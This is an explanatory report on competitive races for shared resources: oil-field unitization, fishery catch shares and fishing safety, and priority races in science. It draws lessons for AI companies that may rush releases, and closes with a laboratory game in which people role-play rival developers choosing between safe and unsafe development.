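The gains from unit management were still large. At West Cement Medrano in Oklahoma, it was adding 70,000 barrels a day by 1951. The operator had closed wells that produced too much gas, and it had returned gas to the reservoir instead of selling it. Partial agreements left much of the waste in place. At the Slaughter field in Texas, producers formed 28 separate units and operating areas, then spent about $156 million on water-injection wells along the boundaries to stop oil from crossing them.

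Yet in 1947 only 12 of about 3,000 US oil fields were fully unitized. By 1975, units covering a whole field produced 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's.

### Why owners could not agree

In the two-farm example, the owners would make a total of $800,000 by operating as a unit and $300,000 by racing. Each owner gets $150,000 from racing, so both would gain from any division of the $800,000 that gave each of them more than that. But one owner could hold out for as much as $650,000 without leaving the other worse off than under the race, so they could still fight over how to divide the extra $500,000.

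Real owners also disagreed about how much oil they had. Each owner's engineers knew most about the rock around its own wells, and other companies had little reason to trust their figures. At the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Owners tended to stay out if their private information suggested that the formula undervalued their lease, while those with disappointing leases were keen to join.

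Owners had to settle their shares permanently before they joined a unit, because they could not fix a bad formula later. A unit operator closes some wells and uses others for injection, so the oil no longer flows as it would have under separate owners, and nobody can work out which lease a barrel came from. Agreement became easier as a field aged and uncertainty fell, but by then much of the damage had happened.

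The US government avoided this problem on land it owned by encouraging companies to form units before they drilled, when nobody knew whose lease was best and they could share by acreage. Companies that did so kept their leases for as long as the unit lasted, and the land no longer counted towards the legal limit on how much each company could lease. In Wyoming, where most of the land was federal, field-wide units produced 82 percent of the oil in 1975.

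Federal land also had larger leases and fewer small companies, so early bargaining may not explain the whole difference. But on older federal fields, where drilling came before bargaining, companies struggled to agree just as companies in Texas did. Drillers found Wyoming's Salt Creek field in 1917, and its producers did not unitize it until 1939. This suggests that timing mattered a good deal, which is relevant to any plan for AI developers to pool their work.

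### Sharing costs as well as oil

An agreement can create a new conflict if an owner's share of output differs from its share of costs. Suppose an owner receives half of a unit's output but pays only a tenth of the cost of injection wells. A set of wells that costs $100,000 and yields $60,000 of extra oil would lose the unit $40,000, but that owner would gain $20,000 and vote for it. If the owner also paid half the cost, it would lose $20,000 and vote against the wells.

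Of 60 unit agreements from the United States and Canada, 47 gave each owner the same share of costs as of output at any given time. These included all 27 agreements that treated the reservoir as a single whole. Another 19 had one set of shares for the years when natural pressure drove the oil and another for the later injection phase. Almost all of these set the changeover in advance, for example at a certain ratio of gas to oil, so that owners could not easily argue for whichever phase paid them more.

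The exceptions were fields where some companies held mostly gas and others mostly oil. Fourteen agreements divided such fields into separate oil and gas areas, and only one of them gave owners equal shares of cost and output across the whole unit.

Prudhoe Bay in Alaska was one of the other 13. Companies found the field in 1968 but did not reach an agreement until 1977. BP received 51 percent of the oil area but only 14 percent of the gas area, while Exxon and ARCO each had 22 percent of the oil and 42 percent of the gas. BP wanted to put gas back underground to push out more oil. ARCO and Exxon wanted to extract liquids from the gas and sell them through the oil pipeline.

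In February 1995 ARCO began sending more of these liquids down the pipeline. BP cut its own shipments by enough to cancel the increase, ARCO raised its shipments again, and BP cancelled that too. BP then went to court and asked to build a second pipeline within the field, which would have protected its share without producing any more oil. BP estimated that ARCO's plan would have reduced the field's output by 60 to 80 million barrels, though BP had an interest in a high figure. The dispute shows that replacing open competition with a formal agreement does not by itself end a race for the resource.

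### Forcing the last owners to join

Compulsory unitization lets a state bring unwilling owners into a unit once enough others agree. Oklahoma passed the first comprehensive law in 1945. It required consent covering 85 percent of the leases, and in 1951 the state lowered the threshold to 63 percent, weighted by acreage. In a sample of 261 Oklahoma units, Libecap and Wiggins found that 134 were formed without unanimous consent.

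State agencies consider more than votes. A model law from the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission (IOGCC), an association of oil-producing states, requires an agency to find that the unit would increase recovery, that the extra oil would be worth the cost, and that the division among owners is "just and reasonable". Courts can review that division. Kramer describes an Arkansas case in which the court overturned a formula because it did not make clear which costs belonged to which phase of production.

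Texas never passed such a law, despite repeated attempts. Small producers there benefited from per-well quotas and exemptions that let them drill more densely, and a unit would have ended that advantage. Regulators had made these concessions to get some control over output, but the concessions strengthened opposition to a better remedy. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* accepts that the political influence of large and small companies partly explains why Texas and Oklahoma differed, but argues that landownership patterns also mattered.

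Some holdouts may have good reason to refuse. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, show that when a field contains both oil and gas, there may be no unit plan that leaves every owner at least as well off as before. Forcing the owners into a unit would then harm at least one of them, even if total output rose. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that a unit can sometimes create less total value than competitive pumping, because no contract can cover everything that might happen in a field and owners who must act together can block one another.

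Owners may also lose bargaining power. Vissing (2017), in *Forced Cooperation vs. Competitive Holdouts*, notes that owners who lose the right to refuse generally get a lower price. Evidence from forced pooling is more reassuring. This related policy makes small landowners combine their plots so that a company can drill a well, usually on a much smaller area than a whole field. In *Lessors of Two Evils* (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy), the economist Rachel Feldman compares leases in New Mexico, which has forced pooling, with leases in Texas, which does not. New Mexico landowners received somewhat higher royalties and more protections, and their upfront payments were no worse. The two states differ in other ways that affect leases, so the comparison does not prove that compulsion helped landowners, but it gives little support to the claim that they always lose from it.

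## Did catch shares end the race to fish?

Fishing boats, like oil producers, work under the rule of capture, and regulators first tried to slow both by capping total output. Oil regulators divided the cap into quotas, but many US fishery regulators set one limit for the whole fleet, let the boats compete for it, and closed the season when the fleet reached it. A low enough limit protected the fish but made the boats race harder.

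A catch share is a right to a fixed part of a fishery's total allowed catch, which its holder can use at any time in the season. In most of the US fisheries where boats had been racing, they slowed down once they had shares. How much safer the change made them, and who lost out from it, varied a good deal.

### Why a catch limit made boats hurry

Suppose regulators cap the catch at 1,000 tonnes, and ten identical boats each land 10 tonnes a day. They reach the cap after ten days, with 100 tonnes each. If one owner buys a bigger boat that lands 20 tonnes a day, the season lasts just over nine days. That owner gets 182 tonnes and the others get 91 each. If everyone buys a bigger boat, the season lasts five days and each boat lands 100 tonnes again, so all ten owners have paid for bigger boats without catching more fish.

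A shorter season also increases the catch a boat loses by waiting out a storm. A boat that stays in port for a day loses 9 percent of its catch to the others in the ten-day season and 18 percent in the five-day season. A boat with a share equal to a tenth of the cap would lose nothing, because it could catch its 100 tonnes on other days.

Halibut boats off Alaska raced this way. In some areas they caught the whole limit in under a week, according to Mongabay. The economist Martin Smith explains in KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017) that so much halibut arrived at once that it had to be frozen. After regulators gave boats individual quotas, catch shares held by individual owners, fishing spread out over most of the year and shops could sell fresh halibut for much of it.

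Smaller scallop boats off the north-eastern United States could fish all year until 2008, when regulators introduced quarterly limits for the fleet. Individual quotas followed in 2010, so the effect of a cap can be separated from the effect of shares. Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan (2022), in *A Safer Catch?*, estimated how much expected revenue it took for a boat to leave port on a windy day. The figure fell from about $2,300 to $1,500 under the quarterly limits, then rose to $6,000 under individual quotas. The first change may have been small because regulators excluded many boats at the same time, which reduced competition.

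### Fewer boats, but bigger ones

Regulators tried to slow the race by limiting who could fish and for how long. Licence holders then bought larger boats, stronger engines and more gear, which economists call capital stuffing. Regulators responded by limiting tonnage, length, horsepower, gear, crew and electronics, and owners spent their money on whatever the rules still allowed. East Texas oil companies had similarly drilled extra wells to raise their quotas.

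Shorter seasons did not help either. On the West Coast, regulators issued about 240 permits for sablefish in 1994. The fleet was still far too large for the catch limit, and between 1995 and 2000 the main season lasted only five to ten days. Regulators moved its date because they knew boats were going out in dangerous conditions, but the season kept getting shorter. In the Gulf of Mexico, the red snapper fleet caught its limit in 52 days in 1995. Regulators later opened the fishery for 10 to 15 days at the start of each month, and boats raced during each opening.

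A government can also pay owners to take their boats out of a fishery. Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026) studied a Pacific Coast programme that spent $46 million to retire more than a third of the groundfish fleet's capacity. Removing boats leaves more fish for the rest, but the remaining boats can still race each other for it unless each has its own catch limit.

In the 1970s the economist Francis Christy proposed dividing the catch limit among individuals. Iceland, New Zealand and several other countries adopted the idea in the 1980s, and the United States had four such programmes by the early 1990s. Congress banned new ones in 1996. Sablefish managers wanted to give each boat its own quota, but to avoid creating an individual quota programme, they had to keep the season too short for boats to catch their full quotas. Regulators had introduced red snapper quotas in 1995, but the ban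 delayed them until 2007.

### What happened in 39 fisheries

For decades, economists relied mainly on individual cases to argue that catch shares ended the race. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) describe the first systematic test. They paired each of 39 US catch-share fisheries, worth a combined $402 million, with a similar fishery that had no catch shares. They then compared how the timing of the catch changed in the two fisheries after one adopted shares. A warm winter or a change in demand that affected both fisheries alike would not distort the result. Boats moving between the paired fisheries could have distorted it, but distance and licence rules made such moves hard.

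They used a Gini coefficient, which economists usually use for income inequality, to measure how unevenly boats spread their landings over the months of the year. A fleet that lands the same amount every month scores 0, and one that lands its whole catch in a single month scores 0.92. A fleet that fishes evenly for six months and not at all for the other six scores 0.50, and spreading the same catch evenly over seven months lowers the score to 0.42.

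On average, catch shares lengthened the fishing season by about a month. The effect varied because some fisheries already had rules that spread out the catch, so they had little racing to stop. The study left out Alaska's crab fisheries, which had some of the shortest seasons in the country, because monthly data weren't available for them. The average may therefore understate how much catch shares can slow an extreme race.

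In a few fisheries, the season shortened. In New England, for example, the cod season lengthened but the haddock season shortened (Birkenbach 2018, *More Value From the Same Fish*). The species whose seasons shortened tended to be cheaper fish that boats caught alongside more valuable ones.

Birkenbach, Cojocaru and colleagues offer an explanation in *Seasonal Harvest Patterns in Multispecies Fisheries*. A boat with quotas for two species has limited fishing time each month. If landing a lot of the valuable species at once would lower its price, the owner earns more by spreading that catch over the year. The cheaper species may sell on a world market where one fleet's landings barely affect the price, so the owner gains little by spreading it out and can catch it early. Norwegian trawlers behaved this way between 2004 and 2006. Cod sold for more than twice as much per kilogram as saithe,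 a related fish, yet boats caught most of their saithe first, then their haddock, and spread their cod more evenly over the year.

The same model gives a reason for caution about the Gini coefficient. When an owner has a quota for only one species and its price never changes, the best plan in the model is to catch the whole quota in the first month, even though nobody else can take it. A short season can therefore be a sensible business decision, and it is evidence of a race only if owners would rather wait but would lose fish to others if they did.

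Longer seasons did not always raise prices. In *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues found mixed results across the same 39 fisheries, with increases mostly where there was a good market for fresh fish. They cite halibut as a success. British Columbia adopted individual quotas in 1991, while Alaskan fishermen were still racing. The share of halibut that British Columbia's wholesalers sold fresh rose from 42 percent to 94 percent, and the price advantage of the province's halibut over Alaskan halibut rose from 15 percent to 70 percent.

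### Fishing in high winds

American commercial fishing workers die on the job at about 30 times the average rate for all industries, and severe weather contributed to 61 percent of fatal vessel accidents between 2000 and 2009. A captain who sails in high wind accepts more danger to fish sooner. Trip and weather records show how often captains did this, so fishing provides the closest historical measure of how racing affects safety.

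*The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (Pfeiffer and Gratz, 2016) examines the West Coast sablefish fishery before and after it adopted individual quotas. The average yearly rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous fishing may be endangered*, the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent. The Coast Guard figure is closer to actual harm, but it only compares two periods, so better training or equipment could explain some of the drop.

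Pfeiffer and colleagues later extended the work to eight fisheries. They counted a day as windy if the average wind speed at the port exceeded a threshold suited to the region, since a rough day in the Gulf of Mexico would be a calm one for a crab boat in the Bering Sea. Where they could, they compared each fishery with a similar one whose rules had not changed much. The table gives results for seven of the eight fisheries. The last column is the change in the share of trips that began on windy days, which is a different measure from the 79 percent in the earlier study.

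| Fishery | Days open before quotas | Days open after | Boats before | Boats after | Trips on windy days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and tanner crab, Alaska | 16.4 | 229 | 188 | 72 | Down 44% |
| Sablefish, West Coast | 8 | 214 | 152 | 91 | Down 40% |
| Red snapper, Gulf of Mexico | 99 | 365 | 240 | 232 | Down 35%, for all reef fish |
| Scallops, Northeast (smaller boats) | 365 | 365 | 285 | 128 | Down 24% |
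| Red king crab, Alaska | 4.5 | 93 | 243 | 70 | No clear change |
| Pacific whiting, West Coast | 161 | 199 | 34 | 23 | No clear change |
| Groundfish trawl, West Coast | 365 | 365 | 114 | 77 | Up more than 50% |

Crews generally became more cautious where quotas replaced a very short season with a long one. Before the change, nearly all Alaskan crab boats set out on the first day, and many made only one trip all season. A crew that waited a day for better weather could have lost the year's catch.

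Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only boats that fished both before and after the change, to check whether cautious captains were simply the ones who stayed in business. In most fisheries the results were similar, which suggests that the same boats changed their behaviour.

Sablefish provides a further test because regulators used two systems in the same year during the ban on new quota programmes. Boats raced in a short main season, then returned for a "mop-up" season in which each boat had a small quota. The share of trips taken on windy days was about 70 percent lower in the mop-up season. The rules may not account for the whole difference, since the seasons fell at different times of year and most boats had only enough mop-up quota for a trip or two. But recklessness does not easily explain the windy trips in the main season, because many of the same fishermen were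 careful a few months later.

King crab and whiting boats had other reasons to hurry, even though their quotas were secure. King crab boats wanted to finish before the snow crab season, and many whiting boats had to leave for Alaska to catch pollock.

The West Coast groundfish trawl fleet had never raced much for fish. Regulators had limited how much each boat could land every two months, which spread fishing over the year and required more days at sea than boats would have chosen. With annual quotas, boats spent fewer days at sea. Many of them also fished for Dungeness crab, shrimp or salmon, where they had no secure share, and may have scheduled their groundfish trips around those races. The 50 percent figure is less certain than the others because the groundfish fleet and its comparison fleets were already following different trends before the quotas began.

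Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that fishing became safer mainly because fishers had more freedom to choose when to fish. Catch shares often give them that freedom, but a limit on how much each boat can land every two months can also provide some of it. A catch share may do little for safety if its owner is in a hurry for another reason.

### The race to qualify for a share

Regulators usually divide the first shares according to past catch. This favours people who depend on the fishery and makes them more likely to support the change, but it also gives everyone a reason to catch more fish before the programme starts.

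Suppose a tonne of scallops sells for $1,000 and costs $1,200 to catch, so nobody would go out for it. If owners expect each tonne on their record to earn them a permanent share worth another $500, they gain $300 by catching it. In Lueck's terms, shares based on past catch turn the fishery from a flow into a stock, which gives people a reason to claim it too early, as they did with land.

In the Northeast scallop fishery, the number of smaller boats grew from 240 in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006 as word spread that regulators might introduce quotas. Regulators responded by setting a control date, after which new entrants could not count on qualifying for quota. This shut out most of the boats that arrived between 2004 and 2007, but their owners had already spent money on fishing for scallops, and the boats had added to the pressure on a stock that regulators were trying to protect. A control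 date works best if regulators announce it before people expect a quota programme.

Equal shares would remove the reason to build up a catch record, though boats might still rush to enter the fishery. Sablefish managers gave every permit holder the same limit in 1997, but switched the next year to three tiers of limits based on past catch. Boats that had been catching the most lose a lot under an equal division.

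### Who kept fishing

Tradable catch shares tend to end up with fewer owners. This is partly a benefit, because a racing fleet has more boats than it needs and owners who leave can sell their shares. But crew members own no shares and get nothing when the boat they work on stops fishing. Mongabay cites a government report on New England's groundfish fleet, which shrank from 601 boats to 450 after catch shares began. About 85 percent of earnings went to 20 percent of fishing operations.

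Hakai Magazine's *Choosing Winners and Losers in Alaska's Crab Fishery* reports that Alaska's crab fisheries had fewer jobs after the quotas, but the remaining jobs lasted longer and paid about as well. *The distributional outcomes of rights-based management in fisheries* found that average daily pay fell slightly for captains, crew and boat owners. Pay also became less unequal and varied less from season to season. The pay figures leave out people who lost their jobs, so these findings address only part of the objection.

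Newcomers face a different problem, because the first owners got their shares free but anyone who starts later has to buy or lease them. In 2017, halibut quota in parts of Alaska cost about $60 per pound. Linda Behnken, who runs the Alaska Longline Fishermen's Association, told Mongabay that this made it very hard for people in coastal towns to enter the fishery. If local owners sell to outsiders, a small port can lose its boats and have no affordable way to get them back.

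*Managing Small-Scale Commercial Fisheries for Adaptive Capacity* (Aguilera, Cole and colleagues, 2015) raises a related concern about crews that depend on switching species. In Monterey Bay, the same crews catch sardines, anchovies or squid, depending on what is plentiful and what sells. When every fishery requires its own expensive permit or share, fewer people can afford to switch.

Regulators can limit some of these losses. With few exceptions, Alaska's halibut programme lets only individuals buy shares, bans leasing, and restricts how much one person can own or one boat can catch. Its crab programme reserves about 11 percent of the catch limit for groups of villages in western Alaska. Such rules spread the economic gain more widely but also reduce it, because they prevent some trades that would have cut costs.

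### Did shares protect the fish?

In *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013) found that the share of the catch under individual quotas had little effect on the condition of groundfish stocks on the west coast of North America, after allowing for differences such as the size and value of each fishery. Nearly all stocks in British Columbia had individual quotas, while boats in Alaska and on the US West Coast mostly competed for a shared limit. The finding gives little support to the claim, often made by supporters of catch shares, that people who own part of a fishery will look after it.

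Most of the stocks in the study were in good shape. On average, boats caught fish at 40 percent of the target rate, and stocks were 33 percent above their target size. Scientists had set catch limits for almost all of them, and boats rarely exceeded those limits. The comparison leaves out stocks that were recovering from overfishing, and the three regions differ in many ways, so catch shares may do more elsewhere. But a well-enforced catch limit is apparently enough for a government that only wants to prevent overfishing. The stronger case for adding catch shares is that they reduce the waste and danger of racing for the permitted catch.

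### Counting each boat's catch

To set a cap, regulators must estimate how many fish there are, usually from surveys, and decide how many the fleet can safely catch. They must also track the fleet's total catch so they know when to close the season. With shares, they must know how much of each species each boat has caught, and who owns or has leased the right to catch it.

US regulators get this information from captains' logbooks, reports from the businesses that buy the fish, and observers on some boats. For surfclams and ocean quahogs, they use tags for the cages that hold the catch. The Center for Agriculture and Food Systems' *Fair Shares* (2026) explains that each tag allows its owner to land a specific amount. An inspector can check a cage against its tag, which is much easier than checking how fast someone fished. A quota on AI compute would need a unit that inspectors could count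 as reliably.

Landings alone can be misleading because boats throw some fish back, often dead. An owner with a fixed quota may throw away small or damaged fish to save the quota for better ones. British Columbia's system tries to count these discarded fish and the species that boats catch by accident. Without those counts, a fleet could appear to stay within its limit while killing many more fish than allowed.

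## Do people cut corners when being first pays?

Racing put fishing crews in more danger, but fishing in a storm doesn't make the catch worse. In other kinds of work, haste can also make the product worse. Scientists usually get more credit for a discovery if they publish it first. Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer encouraged "hasty and careless work".

His complaint is hard to test because in most fields nobody can measure the quality of research separately from the importance of its subject. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of large molecules in living things, is an exception. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the field's records to argue that competition to publish first lowers the quality of research, most of all on the most important projects.

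### Scoring the shape of a protein

Biologists usually find a protein's shape by growing a crystal of it, passing X-rays through the crystal, and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Journals and funders require them to deposit these models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

The archive checks every X-ray model with the same software, so scientists cannot inflate their own scores. One score gives the finest detail the X-ray data can show. Another measures how well the model predicts about a tenth of the data, which the scientist set aside while fitting the model. A third counts the places where the protein bends at an unlikely angle. Hill and Stein combined the three into an index for 20,434 structures, each the first released for its protein.

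In their model, a scientist decides how long to keep improving a protein structure before publishing it. More time makes the structure better, but a rival whose progress the scientist can't see might publish first. The scientist stops sooner if a rival is more likely to exist, if the two probably started at about the same time, or if publishing first brings a much larger reward than publishing second. Important proteins attract more teams, so the model predicts that work on them will be the most rushed.

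To test this, Hill and Stein needed a measure of a project's importance that did not depend on how well the work turned out. They used facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They called this prediction the project's potential. It explained only about 18 percent of the variation in papers' citation ranks, but that was enough to separate promising projects from obscure ones.

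They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 60 percent more likely to end in a race, with the rate rising from about 6 percent to about 10 percent. A race meant that two teams had each deposited nearly the same protein before either result was public. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality scores were about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a project from the 50th percentile to the 24th.

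When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same person, the more promising ones still scored about half a standard deviation lower, which suggests that the gap isn't just due to careless scientists choosing famous proteins. The difference in time was less certain in that comparison. Their measure of time also starts only when the scientist collects the X-ray data, so it misses any hurry in growing the crystal.

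### Haste or harder proteins?

Important proteins could also be harder to solve. Larger molecules generally are, but adjusting for size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as wide a range of protein shapes as possible. These groups published papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had much less to lose if someone else published first.

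On important proteins, the genomics groups' scores dropped by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and other scientists' scores dropped by about 0.4 standard deviations more. The two drops should have been the same size if important proteins were just harder. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition. On the least promising proteins, where there was little to gain from being first, the two kinds of team did work of about the same quality.

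Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups may have cared a little about priority too. But these groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins, so they are an imperfect stand-in for scientists without rivals. They also took over a year less, on average, to go from data to deposit, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and this speed did not make their work worse. A short gap between finishing an AI model and releasing it is likewise weak evidence of carelessness unless we know what the company did in that time.

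Another of Hill and Stein's results fits their argument less well. Structures that ended up in a race were finished about five months faster than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the risk of a race, and that whether one happened is a poor measure of that risk. They therefore looked at human proteins, which attract more teams because of their medical uses, and estimated that the extra competition lowered quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate is valid only if human proteins have no other feature that affects quality. The same calculation also implies that going from no chance of a race to a guaranteed one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is too much to take literally. Because of these problems, the comparison with the genomics groups is better evidence.

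Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, in which the difficulty of the protein could not affect the answers. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied its description. Biologists who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72 percent, compared with 57 percent for those who expected a middling journal. In a second question, biologists told that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was very unlikely planned to finish in 17.

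The biologists also said which of six checks they would make before submitting the paper. When a rival was likely, their score for these checks fell by only 3.4 percent, but by 5 to 10 percent for repeating the main experiments or running extra ones. They may have planned to work longer hours instead of skipping checks, or not wanted to admit to skipping them. Only 309 of about 3,000 biologists completed the survey. Hill and Stein sent the same questions to researchers in nine other fields, from ecology to optics. When a rival was likely, researchers in every field planned to take less time, and those in nearly all fields had a lower score for checks.

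Hill and Stein give three conditions under which other fields should behave like structural biology. People must agree on which projects are most promising, they must lose something by coming second, and extra time must reliably improve the work. AI companies seem to meet the first condition, since they build similar products for similar customers. Whether they meet the third depends on how they would use a few more months. The comparison is good if they would use the time for testing and repairs, but they might add features instead. Companies also have reasons to be careful that scientists mostly lack, because customers can leave and injured people can sue.

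### Paying to repair rushed work

A rushed result does less harm if others can easily improve it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species in 1960. If he had hurried and covered only 350, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

A poor protein structure is harder to repair. Suppose a biologist could spend a year on a good structure but rushes out a worse one in six months. A second team that wants the good one will usually have to grow a new crystal and spend the full year, so the two teams together spend 18 months on work that could have been done in 12.

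Later teams' structures closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality between the original work and what Hill and Stein think the genomics groups would have produced. But the best version of a structure appeared 4.1 years after the first, on average. In the meantime, a poor structure might show roughly how a protein works but be too blurred for designing drugs. About 35 percent of the first structures from scientists outside the genomics groups fell short of a common standard of detail for drug design.

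Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They multiply the number of repeat structures by the cost of solving one, which they put at about $120,000. The highest figure counts every repeat, including those that did not improve on the original. Even the lower figures could be too high, because a second team can sometimes save work by using the first structure as a guide.

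An AI company can often improve a model on its own servers without starting again, so such a model is more like Sibley's survey than a protein structure. But the company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, or undo harm that happened before the improvement.

Work can also be worse without being premature. Other scientists can use an early structure, and Hill and Stein do not say that science would be better with less competition. People can benefit from a flawed AI model in the same way.

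### Second place still pays

In economists' models of innovation races, the winner often takes everything, as the first applicant for a patent usually does. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what the loser of a scientific race gets. They found 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams deposited their structures before either was public.

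The losing team's paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the winner's, or 44 percent of the two papers' total. Most losing teams still published, though they were nearly 20 percent less likely to do so in a leading journal. In some races, being well known was a larger advantage than being first. When a little-known team beat a well-known one, the winner received 46 percent of the two papers' citations.

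These races were nearly over when the loser found out, so they leave out teams that gave up earlier. Including those teams might make the loser's share smaller.

Even a modest penalty for coming second can make rushing worthwhile, because a small head start may be enough to win. Suppose two teams work equally fast, and careful work is worth 100 if published first and 79 if published second, a 21 percent penalty. If both teams are careful, each has an even chance of coming first and can expect 89.5 on average. If one team instead rushes just enough to be sure of publishing first, it gains as long as its less careful work is still worth more than 89.5.

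| Penalty for coming second | Expected value if both teams are careful | Rushing pays if it lowers the work's value by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (measured in citations) | 89.5 | 10.5% |
| 59% (what scientists expect) | 70.5 | 29.5% |
| 100% (winner takes all) | 50 | 50% |

The middle row comes from a survey of 822 structural biologists. They expected the loser of a race to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. They also estimated a 27 percent chance of losing a race after submitting a paper but before publishing it, while the rate in the data was about 3 percent. The survey described a more prestigious project than most, but the biologists were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their answers with the results of similar projects.

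If AI executives overrate first place in the same way, they could rush even in a market where coming second does them little harm. But executives can use sales figures and market research to correct their estimates, while a scientist may lose only one or two races in a career and so have little experience to learn from.

Teams that lost before they had finished their work took about 1.4 years longer over their projects than teams that lost after depositing a structure, and they tended to add more structures and study what the protein does. The data leave out teams that gave up, so those that persisted may have been unusually determined. Even so, this suggests that people hurry most while they can still win. An AI company that can no longer be first with some ability may have more reason to be thorough.

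Some journals have tried to reduce the disadvantage of finishing second. *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* adopted "scoop protection" policies, under which they consider papers whose findings another team has recently published. Structural biologists once had an informal rule that discouraged the races themselves. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. The team could then take its time, which resembles Kitch's case for early patents. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

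### Switching the reward on

For *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) ran a laboratory experiment with 260 students at Arizona State University. They could control who faced a rival, unlike Hill and Stein, who studied real research.

Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, which hid blue and yellow, and had to guess which colour was more common. Students could uncover one tile a second and guess whenever they liked. They earned 15 cents for a right guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one. Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded guesses of an earlier player and earned nothing on a grid if that player had already guessed it correctly.

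Students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than students playing alone, and were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. Those playing alone also had a reason to hurry, because a faster guess left time for more grids, so competition added to the haste that time pressure already caused.

In another version, students had to solve a sum before uncovering each tile, so they could beat a rival by calculating faster instead of guessing sooner. Competition again reduced accuracy by 7 points, and Tiokhin and Derex found no sign that it made students calculate faster. In other experiments, people worked harder when they competed. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their students had the easier option of guessing with less evidence. An AI company might face a similar choice between hiring more testers and testing less, but it has far more resources than a student for maintaining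 quality.

The journal approved the hypotheses and analysis before Tiokhin and Derex collected their data, which makes it unlikely that they picked out a chance result. A bad guess on one grid did not affect the next, and they suspect that people would take more care if later success depended on earlier answers, so the pressure to cut corners may be weaker for a company that builds each product on the last. On the other hand, the recorded rivals could not speed up in response, and two live competitors might have pushed each other into guessing even earlier.

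Tiokhin and Derex switched the reward for being first on or off, and the loser always got nothing. Their experiment therefore can't show whether people would slow down if second place earned a larger reward. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan studied that question in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, using a computer model in which successful research habits spread. Rewarding priority led the simulated scientists to use smaller samples, but the effect was weaker when second place earned a larger reward or when each study cost more to set up.

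More competition does not necessarily lower the quality of research. *Competition for publication-based rewards* (Felgenhauer) models researchers who can get a publishable result by running honest experiments or by putting effort into manipulating one. When more researchers compete, each expects a smaller reward, so manipulation may no longer be worth the effort. But this argument is about deliberate deception, which takes extra effort, whereas a scientist who skips a check saves time.

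### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

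A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of their moves that were unsafe. For a player who chose only unsafe moves, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had played unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

Players also earned a few points each round. The table works out what a player could expect from a nine-round race, counting these points.

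| Maximum risk | Both always play safe | Both always play unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A single unsafe move was enough to beat a safe rival, and it earned a high payoff even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. But if both players always played unsafe at that level of risk, they lost almost everything.

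Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The experimenters later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, whose members played unsafe more often than the others.

They then looked for other patterns among 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. If a rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do so next more than doubled. The experiment does not establish that one move caused the next, because each player's choices also depended on everything earlier in the race, but AI companies might copy one another's shortcuts in the same way.

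The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind seemed more likely to switch to unsafe play. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that left out each player's first move. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose unsafe moves slightly more often. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it.

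Players risked only their own winnings, while much of the harm from an AI model may fall on outsiders, so a company has less reason to be careful. But unlike the players, who were strangers in a short game, a company also has to think about regulators and its reputation, and its staff may object to a dangerous release.

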